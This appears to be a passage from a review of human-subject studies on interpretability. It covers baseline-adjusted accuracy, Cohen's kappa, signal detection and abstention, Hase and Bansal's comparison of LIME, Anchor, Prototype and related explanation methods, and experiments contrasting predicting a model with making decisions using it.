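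Accurate models also make few mistakes that a test can use. Nguyen wanted up to 50 texts for each combination of label and correctness, but the newsgroup network was right 94% of the time, and one combination had only nine texts. The networks were right on 62% of the film reviews and 69% of the newsgroup messages that workers saw, so the test was only partly balanced.

Researchers can avoid some of these drawbacks by reporting accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. Shown ten words highlighted by one of Nguyen's better methods, workers guessed the film network's label 91% of the time when it was right and 77% of the time when it was wrong. Weighting the two groups equally gives a score of 84%. Weighting them by the network's actual accuracy of 83% gives 88%. This is only a rough estimate for ordinary reviews, because people might answer differently if they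 saw fewer errors.

### Control groups and the best simple strategy

Researchers can also account for baseline strategies by testing people without explanations and subtracting that score from the score with explanations. People can give their own answers in either condition, so the benefit of doing so largely cancels out. This requires more participants, or a second round of testing in which practice and fatigue may affect the result. High scores without explanations also leave little room for improvement, so some researchers divide the gain by the largest gain still possible.

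Scores can also rise because people learn a better guessing strategy. Feedback raised forward-simulation scores for Vicki from 21% to 51%, but a person who always guessed Vicki's most common answer to their question would have scored 31%. About a third of the improvement could have come from learning that answer. The remaining 20 points are better evidence that people had learned how Vicki responded to different images.

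In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed participants two copies of a picture, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would make one small component of an image classifier respond more strongly. Participants who saw example images that made the component respond strongly were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no examples. Always picking the copy that left the main object most visible scored 63%, and random guessing would score 50%. The examples therefore appear 17 points better than random guessing, 7 points better than no examples and only 4 points better than the simple strategy.

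This comparison depends on the researcher thinking of the right strategies. It may also be unfair to participants, who can't know in advance which of several strategies will score best. And two people can get the same score in different ways, so matching the score of a simple strategy doesn't prove that anyone used it. Zimmermann and colleagues could not check whether participants used the main-object strategy, because it gave no clear answer in about a third of the trials. For three other simple strategies, such as always picking the copy with its centre uncovered, they used a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how closely participants' choices matched those of the strategy.

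### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In its ordinary form, the agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side gives each answer. Suppose a filter delivers 90% of messages and a person always predicts "deliver". They agree 90% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so always guessing the most common output gives a kappa of 0.

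Ordinary kappa does not remove the benefit of giving one's own answer. In the earlier example, the person and the filter agree on 78% of messages. If half of the messages are spam and both say "spam" half of the time, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.56. This score is entirely due to both of them being good at recognising spam, but it could be mistaken for respectable evidence that the person understands the filter.

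Geirhos and colleagues calculate the expected agreement from the two accuracies instead. For this pair it is 78%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between the two versions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

The accuracy-adjusted version requires a correct answer to every item, which many real questions don't have. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it can't be calculated when both sides are always right, and that a difference in accuracy between them limits its maximum. With accuracies of 90% and 85%, the highest possible agreement is 95%, so kappa can't exceed (0.95 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.77. Goel and colleagues add that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. In a test with many possible outputs, a person would get credit for expecting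 a mistake even if they predicted a different mistake from the one the system made.

### Telling failures from successes

Signal-detection measures separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their general tendency to give one answer. In success prediction, a hit is predicting a failure when the model does fail, and a false alarm is predicting a failure when it succeeds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

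sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling failures from successes. The value of c is positive for people who are reluctant to predict failure and negative for people who are quick to predict it. The table shows three hypothetical people.

| Person | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if the model is right 85% of the time | Accuracy on a balanced test |
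|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 77% | 70% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 63% | 70% |
| Always predicts success | 0% | 0% | n/a | n/a | 85% | 50% |

The trusting and suspicious people are equally good at recognising failures, but their accuracy differs by 14 points under ordinary conditions. The person who always predicts success has the highest accuracy of the three, even though they can't recognise failures at all.

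Researchers calculate the hit rate only from failures and the false-alarm rate only from successes, so they don't need equal numbers of each, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes for a similar comparison. They still need enough of both. If a model gets 85 of 100 ordinary items right, the hit rate is based on only 15 failures and is very uncertain. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for failures and successes, and researchers have to adjust rates of exactly 0% or 100% before entering them.

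A change in bias can look like better understanding. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected 43.8% of an AI's wrong advice with one interface and 35.4% with another. People using the first interface also rejected more of the correct advice, 32.2% compared with 22.6%. Sensitivity works out to about 0.3 for the first interface and 0.4 for the second, so people using the first were more inclined to reject any advice and no better at spotting bad advice.

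If participants rate their confidence, researchers can instead use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read a language model's explanations and judged whether its answers were correct. The AUC for the models' own confidence was about 0.75 to 0.78.

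In forward simulation, signal-detection measures, like ordinary kappa, can give a high score to someone who knows nothing about the filter. If a hit means predicting "spam" when the filter labels a message spam, the person who gives their own answer has a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 22%. Their d′ is about 1.5, higher than that of anyone in the table.

### Declining to answer

Baseline scores are harder to work out when people can skip items. Someone who answers only the easiest question in a test of ten can get 100% of their answers right. An earlier paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), separated coverage, the share of items for which people think they can predict the output, from precision, the share of those predictions that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all items that people predict correctly. The table gives this share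 for the income classifier in the *Anchors* study. Its last column shows the expected score if people had tossed a coin for every item they skipped.

| Explanations seen | Coverage | Precision | Correct, out of all items | With coin tosses for skipped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 54% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 72% |
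| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 81% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 73% |

After one explanation, anchors are far ahead of LIME on precision, far behind on correct predictions out of all items, and slightly ahead if skipped items count as coin tosses. After two explanations, LIME leads on every measure. The exact figures are uncertain because only about half of the 26 students saw each type of explanation for this classifier, but they show why precision alone isn't enough to judge which explanation is better.

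Perfect precision after one anchor is still an achievement, because the students recognised when the rule applied and held back when it didn't, as someone deciding whether to rely on a system should. Without explanations, they were confident enough to predict four items out of five but were right barely more often than a coin flip would have been.

How often a person should decline to predict depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be. A similar trade-off applies to language models that can decline to answer. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of its correct answers.

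If people can skip items, an explanation that applies to very few inputs can still score well. Hase and Bansal prevented this by requiring a prediction for every item. Forced answers make scores easier to compare but mix real predictions with guesses. Nguyen also required an answer every time but asked workers how confident they were, so a researcher can later calculate accuracy at different levels of coverage.

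## A controlled comparison of five explanation methods in 2020

The tests in 2018 had not settled whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do with new inputs. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods in a single experiment. They designed it so that participants would gain little from guessing and the explanations would not reveal the answers. They found a clear improvement in only two cases, and the evidence for both is weak.

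The participants were 32 undergraduates. They had to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics because some of the explanations involve probabilities. Hase and Bansal left out two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished extremely quickly. Ten people took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

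The study used two classification tasks. One was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other was to use facts such as a person's marital status and working hours to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers were neural networks far smaller than current language models.

### Five ways to explain an output

The hypothetical spam filter blocks the harmless message "Are you free for lunch on Friday?" because it contains the word "free". The table shows how each method might explain this.

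| Method | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| LIME | "Free" counts strongly towards blocking, and the other words hardly count |
| Anchor | If a message contains "free", the filter almost always blocks it |
| Prototype | The message resembles "Claim your free phone here", mainly because of "free" |
| Decision Boundary | The filter would deliver "Are you available for lunch on Friday?" |
| Composite | All four of these together |

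LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. To explain the output for a sentence, LIME makes many copies with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula, g, starts from a baseline and adds a weight for each word that is present. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

over all the copies z. Here f(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, and π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original. The weights therefore describe the classifier's behaviour only around that one sentence, and they describe it badly if the effects of the words don't simply add up. Hase and Bansal limited each explanation to five features and showed participants the weights, the baseline and the total.

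Ribeiro and colleagues' algorithm builds an anchor by adding conditions to a rule, one at a time, until at least 95% of the altered inputs that meet the rule get the same output as the original. Among the rules that pass, it gives priority to those that apply to more inputs.

The idea for the Prototype method came from image recognition. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Hase and Bansal's version compares a whole sentence or income record with stored examples and gives it the label of the most similar one. Similarity is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two in the network's internal representation, so it is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Participants saw the closest example and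 up to six features that made it a good match. Prototype is itself a classifier and cannot explain an existing one, so its results and LIME's are for different models.

The Decision Boundary method generated 10,000 altered versions of an input and selected one that got the opposite output with as few edits as possible. Participants saw the edits one by one, with the classifier's score after each. The Composite method combined the other four because Hase and Bansal expected them to provide complementary information.

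### The two tests

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

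The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, participants saw the same 16 or 32 inputs, each with its correct label and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of each input. In the second round, they also saw explanations of the original outputs. A program made the edits by replacing a few words with similar ones or by changing one to three facts in an income record.

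Hase and Bansal combined four controls, each of which prevents a particular kind of misleading result.

| Control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Participants never see an explanation of the output they have to predict | Reading the answer off the explanation, which is easy with LIME because it includes the predicted probability |
| Participants first make predictions without explanations | Crediting explanations with what people learned from the examples alone |
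| The classifier is right on half of the items for each label | Scoring well by giving the correct label |
| Participants must answer every item | Favouring explanations that apply to only a few inputs |

Practice may have helped participants in the second round, as in the *Anchors* study, so Hase and Bansal go too far when they attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. By then, participants had already thought about every test item once, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the fixed order of the rounds. They also object that the correct labels serve no purpose in the training examples and can bias participants.

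Fatigue or forgetting could explain why most methods produced no clear improvement. Practice can't explain that, though it could explain some of any improvement that did occur. Some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when making predictions, so the forward test partly measured memory.

### Small gains and wide intervals

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 70.7% for income records. The table shows the change in their accuracy once they had explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

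| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
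| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

The table groups the same predictions in two ways, by dataset (film reviews or income records) and by test (forward or counterfactual). LIME's gain on income records (p = .014) therefore combines both tests, while Prototype's gain on the counterfactual test (p = .032) combines both datasets. None of the other changes is clearly different from zero.

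Two results below .05 among twenty comparisons are weak evidence that explanations had an effect. If they had none, one result in twenty would fall below .05 on average, and the chance of getting at least two would be about 26% if the comparisons were independent. That figure is only a rough guide, because each prediction counts twice and the comparisons are therefore not independent. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would require a p-value below .0025, and neither result is close to that.

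The experiment doesn't show that the other methods are useless. Its 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four per combination, so the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for LIME's gain on income records runs from 2 to 20 points. A gain of 10 points, which would be useful, falls within 18 of the 20 intervals. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of this uncertainty.

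### An explanation that helped and one that failed

Two items from the counterfactual test show how an explanation can help or fail to help a person make a prediction. In the first, the classifier had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict whether it would also label an edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," as positive, and it did.

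LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which added up to 1.04 with the baseline. The main negative word, "sucks", had a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with the milder "bothers". Even if "bothers" counted just as heavily against the film, the total would be about 0.8, high enough for a positive label. Prototype matched the original to a review that called a film "a perfectly acceptable widget" despite its faults, and gave "but" and "funny" as reasons for the match. Both words remained after the edit.

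Of the six participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, three had answered correctly without them and five answered correctly with them. These numbers are very small, and anyone who assumed that the edit made no difference would also have been right.

In the second item, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After participants saw explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct, and no method improved accuracy.

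The anchor for the original sentence was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule no longer applied. A sufficient condition is little help when people must predict the output after that condition is gone. They need to know which features were necessary for the original output.

LIME's explanation was misleading. It picked out five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight between -0.04 and 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. Without these five words the total would still be 0.91, so a participant who trusted the weights would have expected the label to stay positive.

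Decision Boundary gave a different negative sentence, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". It was hard to tell whether the edited sentence was similar to this one in the ways that affected the classifier's prediction. Prototype gave a matching review but didn't identify the important words, so participants couldn't see why the two matched.

Hase and Bansal accept that many of their edited sentences are unnatural, such as one containing "vibrant with devoid events", but consider them fair test items because the classifier produces an output for any input. However, a person who predicts its outputs badly for such sentences may still predict them well for ordinary reviews.

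### Later studies of images and text

Later experiments also found that explanations helped with some classifiers but not others. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to a single condition, so nobody repeated the test with explanations. Participants studied images with the classifier's outputs, and some also saw heat maps of the areas that influenced those outputs. They all then predicted the outputs for new images without heat maps. Each of the three rounds had five training images and seven test images, and participants could look back at the training images during the test.

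The first classifier was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had trained without heat maps correctly predicted 63% of its outputs, while those who had trained with Grad-CAM, the most helpful of six heat-map methods, predicted 84%. Two other methods also produced significant gains. The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. Three methods produced significant gains there too, but SmoothGrad was the only one that did so for both classifiers.

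No method helped with the third classifier, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A person who sees snow highlighted behind a wolf can easily guess the rule. If the highlight is on a fox's ear, they still have to work out whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted areas looked alike in both classes. With only three classifiers, though, other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

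Colin and colleagues also showed one group heat maps that had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether seeing any heat map made people pay more attention. On huskies and wolves, this group scored slightly lower than people who saw no heat maps, so the gains from real heat maps were probably not due to extra attention.

The results with text were closer to Hase and Bansal's. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 people on classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so judging the reviews themselves would not have helped participants much in predicting a classifier's output. Participants guessed the output for a review, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, watching the output change as they typed. During training, they also saw explanations after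 each guess. The study placed a test item after every two training items to reduce forgetting.

One classifier added up a weight for each word, a type of model that researchers often consider easy to interpret. Participants who saw the weights guessed 54.5% of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other classifier used BERT, an early language model. The table shows the results for BERT, including those for two explanations taken from a simpler "student" model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT.

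| Explanation in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews edited so that the output changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (another feature attribution) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the student model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 influential words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the classifier's output, but people who had seen the list of influential words changed the output far more often than people who had seen no explanations. This editing task is close to the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, in which people find the edit themselves. It can detect partial knowledge that a prediction test misses. Someone who knows that a few words make a review look fake can remove them, but to predict the output they would also need to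 know how the classifier weighs everything else.

The guessing scores may also understate what people learned, because they include guesses participants made during the training phase, some before they had seen many explanations.

A later experiment gives some support to LIME's gain on income records. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), 80 online workers judged whether increasing one feature of an input would increase a model's output. Workers with LIME explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those without explanations and 41% for those with SHAP, another feature attribution method. But a LIME weight estimates how a feature affects the output for similar inputs, so these workers were shown something close to the answer.

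The same researchers trained an algorithm to predict the income classifier's outputs. It did best with LIME, second best with Anchor and worst with no explanation, the same order as Hase and Bansal's participants. Unlike the participants, the algorithm received explanations of the test items themselves, which makes this agreement less informative.

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) reused the four-phase forward test with a program that looks for unusual reviews, and found no general benefit from explanations. *Why not both?* (2023), by contrast, found that people who had seen explanations were better at predicting a model's outputs than people who had seen only its predictions, but no better at detecting its mistakes.

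### Ratings of explanations

Asking people how good an explanation is would take much less work than testing them, so Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 in answer to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for both datasets. For income records, LIME was rated 5.4 and had the largest gain in accuracy, but Composite was rated 5.1 and had a gain of only 0.3 points. Prototype got the lowest rating for income records, 4.2, although it had the largest gain on the counterfactual test overall.

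Ratings of individual explanations did not predict accuracy either. In the second round of the counterfactual test, participants rated an explanation and then predicted the output for the edited input. The estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. A modest link is still possible within these ranges, and Hase and Bansal don't claim to have ruled one out.

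People can also find an explanation convincing when the output is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps and prototype explanations of image classifiers with nearly 1,000 people, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. Participants also often disagreed with the prototype classifiers about which parts of images looked alike. Prototype explanations take the form "this looks like that", so they are hard to use if the reader can't see the resemblance.

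Ratings may be more informative when explanations are accurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would label wavy lines. The label depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map showed people where to look. The researchers moved the highlighted area so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. The heat maps stayed visible during the test but did not reveal the answer, because peaks and valleys looked the same on them.

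| Share of the correct stretch highlighted | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and many of the others did little better than chance. With the least accurate heat maps, more than a third of people believed they understood the AI, although the group could barely predict its labels.

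When the heat maps were fully correct, people's ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). With less accurate heat maps (85%, 70% and 55%), most of the correlations were close to zero. At 70% and 55%, this is probably because nearly everyone was close to guessing, so the differences between their scores were mostly luck. Luck explains less at 85%, where some people did predict the labels well, but most of the group's ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

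## Predicting a model compared with making decisions with it

Most people who use an AI system can see its output, so they do not need to predict it. They have to decide whether to follow it. Experiments that measured both prediction and decision-making found that a display that helps people predict a model may not help them use it, and that an explanation can improve decisions without improving predictions.

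### Estimating apartment prices with a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot $1,000.

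In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in how it looked.

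After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Write m for the model's prediction, g for the participant's guess of it, u for their own estimate and a for the actual price. The researchers measured

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − u|

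price error = |a − u|.

The table gives the averages for the first ten apartments, which had ordinary layouts, from the version of the paper published in 2021.

| Model | People | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
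| Eight features, hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | 252 | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People who could see the coefficients of a two-feature model predicted its output much better than any other group, while those who could see the coefficients of an eight-feature model made the largest errors. This fits Lipton's stricter sense of simulatability, because a sum with eight terms is harder to work out than one with two.

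Better prediction did not lead people to follow the model more closely. The researchers had expected participants to trust the visible two-feature model most and the hidden eight-feature model least, but the average deviations from the two models' predictions were only $4,000 apart (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Participants would have gained from following the model, because its predictions were more accurate than theirs on average. They still did far better than people who had no model.

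### Noticing the model's large mistakes

The last two apartments had odd layouts that made the model's predictions far too high. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms, even though they leave less room for everything else.

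For the invented apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). For the real one, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw the coefficients gave less accurate prices. People without a model priced this apartment more accurately than people with one. The invented apartment has no actual price, so it is the researchers' judgement that the model overpriced it, although the group without a model also valued it lower. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, produced the same main results.

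Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible coefficients made mistakes harder to correct. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. People may also have anchored on their guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could work out its inflated price, so their guesses were high. Those who saw no coefficients wrongly assumed the model would allow for the layout, and guessed below its actual prediction. If anchoring did affect the estimates, this mistake about the model helped them value the apartment more sensibly.

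In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Unlike deviation, this measure separates people who change their minds from people who agreed with the model all along. Weight of advice also showed no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. People who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the two large mistakes this time, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment and had their own first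 estimate as an anchor.

The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because, in a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients gave first estimates for later apartments that were already close to the model's predictions. They had probably started to price apartments the way the model did. That is good evidence of learning, but people who price like the model are less useful as an independent check on it.

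The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of predicting the model's output. People who could see the coefficients still stayed closer to the inflated predictions for two invented apartments, so anchoring on a guess of that output cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant, which supports the idea that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the layout. But the message also told people to take the layout into account, which they may have read as a hint to disagree with the model.

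### Judging the fat content of meals

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave prediction and decision tasks to separate groups. Both groups saw 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and a simulated AI answered it correctly 75% of the time.

In the prediction task, 183 people saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this an inductive explanation because people have to infer the pattern themselves. For the other half, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, which the researchers call deductive. Some explanations contained visible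 errors, such as listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, without seeing the true figure. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with both types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
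| The same, when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Own decision correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

The prediction scores gave no reason to choose either type of explanation. In the decision task, people corrected the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw similar meals (p = 0.01), although they preferred the ingredient lists. People who saw both types were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations and 46% for people without an AI.

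How much the advantage with mistakes matters depends on how often the AI makes them. With two possible answers,

accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × w,

where m is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its correct recommendations that people accept and w is the share of its wrong ones that they reject. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, this gives 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If r and w stayed the same and the AI were right 95% of the time, ingredient lists would lead by 79% to 77%. That lead would come from the small difference between 78% and 81%, which could be due to chance.

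People might also have rejected more wrong recommendations only because they were more willing to reject any recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal-detection measures to this problem. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.1 for similar meals and 0.8 for ingredient lists. Similar meals therefore seem to have helped people recognise bad advice, but the estimate is rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation.

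The equal prediction scores are weaker evidence than they look. Participants in the prediction task knew the true fat content, so anyone who always assumed the AI was right would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that participants scored. A test on which people do worse than this simple strategy may not detect a difference in understanding. Balanced items like those Hase and Bansal used would have removed the strategy's advantage, and a better prediction test might have ranked the two explanations as the decision task did.

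The tasks also differed in other ways. Explanations in the decision task stated the AI's recommendation, and participants earned $5 for that task, compared with $2 for the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their AI was simulated, as in a third of the experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. The review warns that people may behave differently with a real system.

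### Measuring both in the same people

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people do both tasks and then choose whether to hand decisions over to the AI, which estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw no explanations, another saw feature attributions, and the other two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to a house that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000. One of these two groups saw point explanations, which give a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 90 square metres. The other saw interval explanations, which give a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres.

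1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and the explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's output. Afterwards they saw the right answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether the AI's estimate or their own would count towards their chance of winning a gift card.

In the first part, people with interval explanations estimated prices better than the group without explanations, and in the third they chose the AI more often. In the second part, no group was significantly better at predicting the AI. The interval explanations apparently helped people use the AI's estimates when they could see them, but did not teach them to predict those estimates.

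The participants' price estimates could have improved without the understanding that Röber and colleagues infer from them. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so just moving closer to its visible estimate would have helped. Choosing the AI more often does not prove good judgement either, because the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy to test whether people avoided it when it was unreliable. The effect on choices also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. With about 59 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in prediction.

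### Why the two measures can differ

The two tasks require different knowledge. A person has to know something about the hypothetical spam filter to predict that it will block the lunch invitation, but they can overrule it just by reading the message and seeing that it is harmless. Someone who knows the filter's rule can predict that it will deliver the message about a parcel fee, but they can't tell from the rule whether that message is a scam.

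Knowing the rule would help with a decision if it led the person to look harder at messages where the rule is likely to fail, but people may not make that effort. Buçinca and colleagues point out that a prediction task forces participants to study the AI and its explanation, while in a decision task they can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in their prediction task found ingredient lists more demanding than similar meals. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided checking the lists and relied too much on the AI.

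A follow-up gives this account some support. Eleven people, most of them graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. But eleven people are too few to rule out chance, and they differed from the online workers in other ways.

The apartment experiments suggest that people can also focus on the wrong thing. Those studying the coefficients had enough information to see that the model overvalued bathrooms, but they were less likely to correct for it until a message directed their attention back to the apartment.

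### When prediction is the skill that matters

*CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason with explanations, defends prediction tests because it considers understanding an AI's predictions a "necessary prerequisite" for working well with it. It also describes prediction as a basis for auditing and improving models. "Necessary" is too strong when people can check each output themselves. For example, someone can catch a spam filter's mistakes by reading the messages, even if they can't predict any of its decisions.

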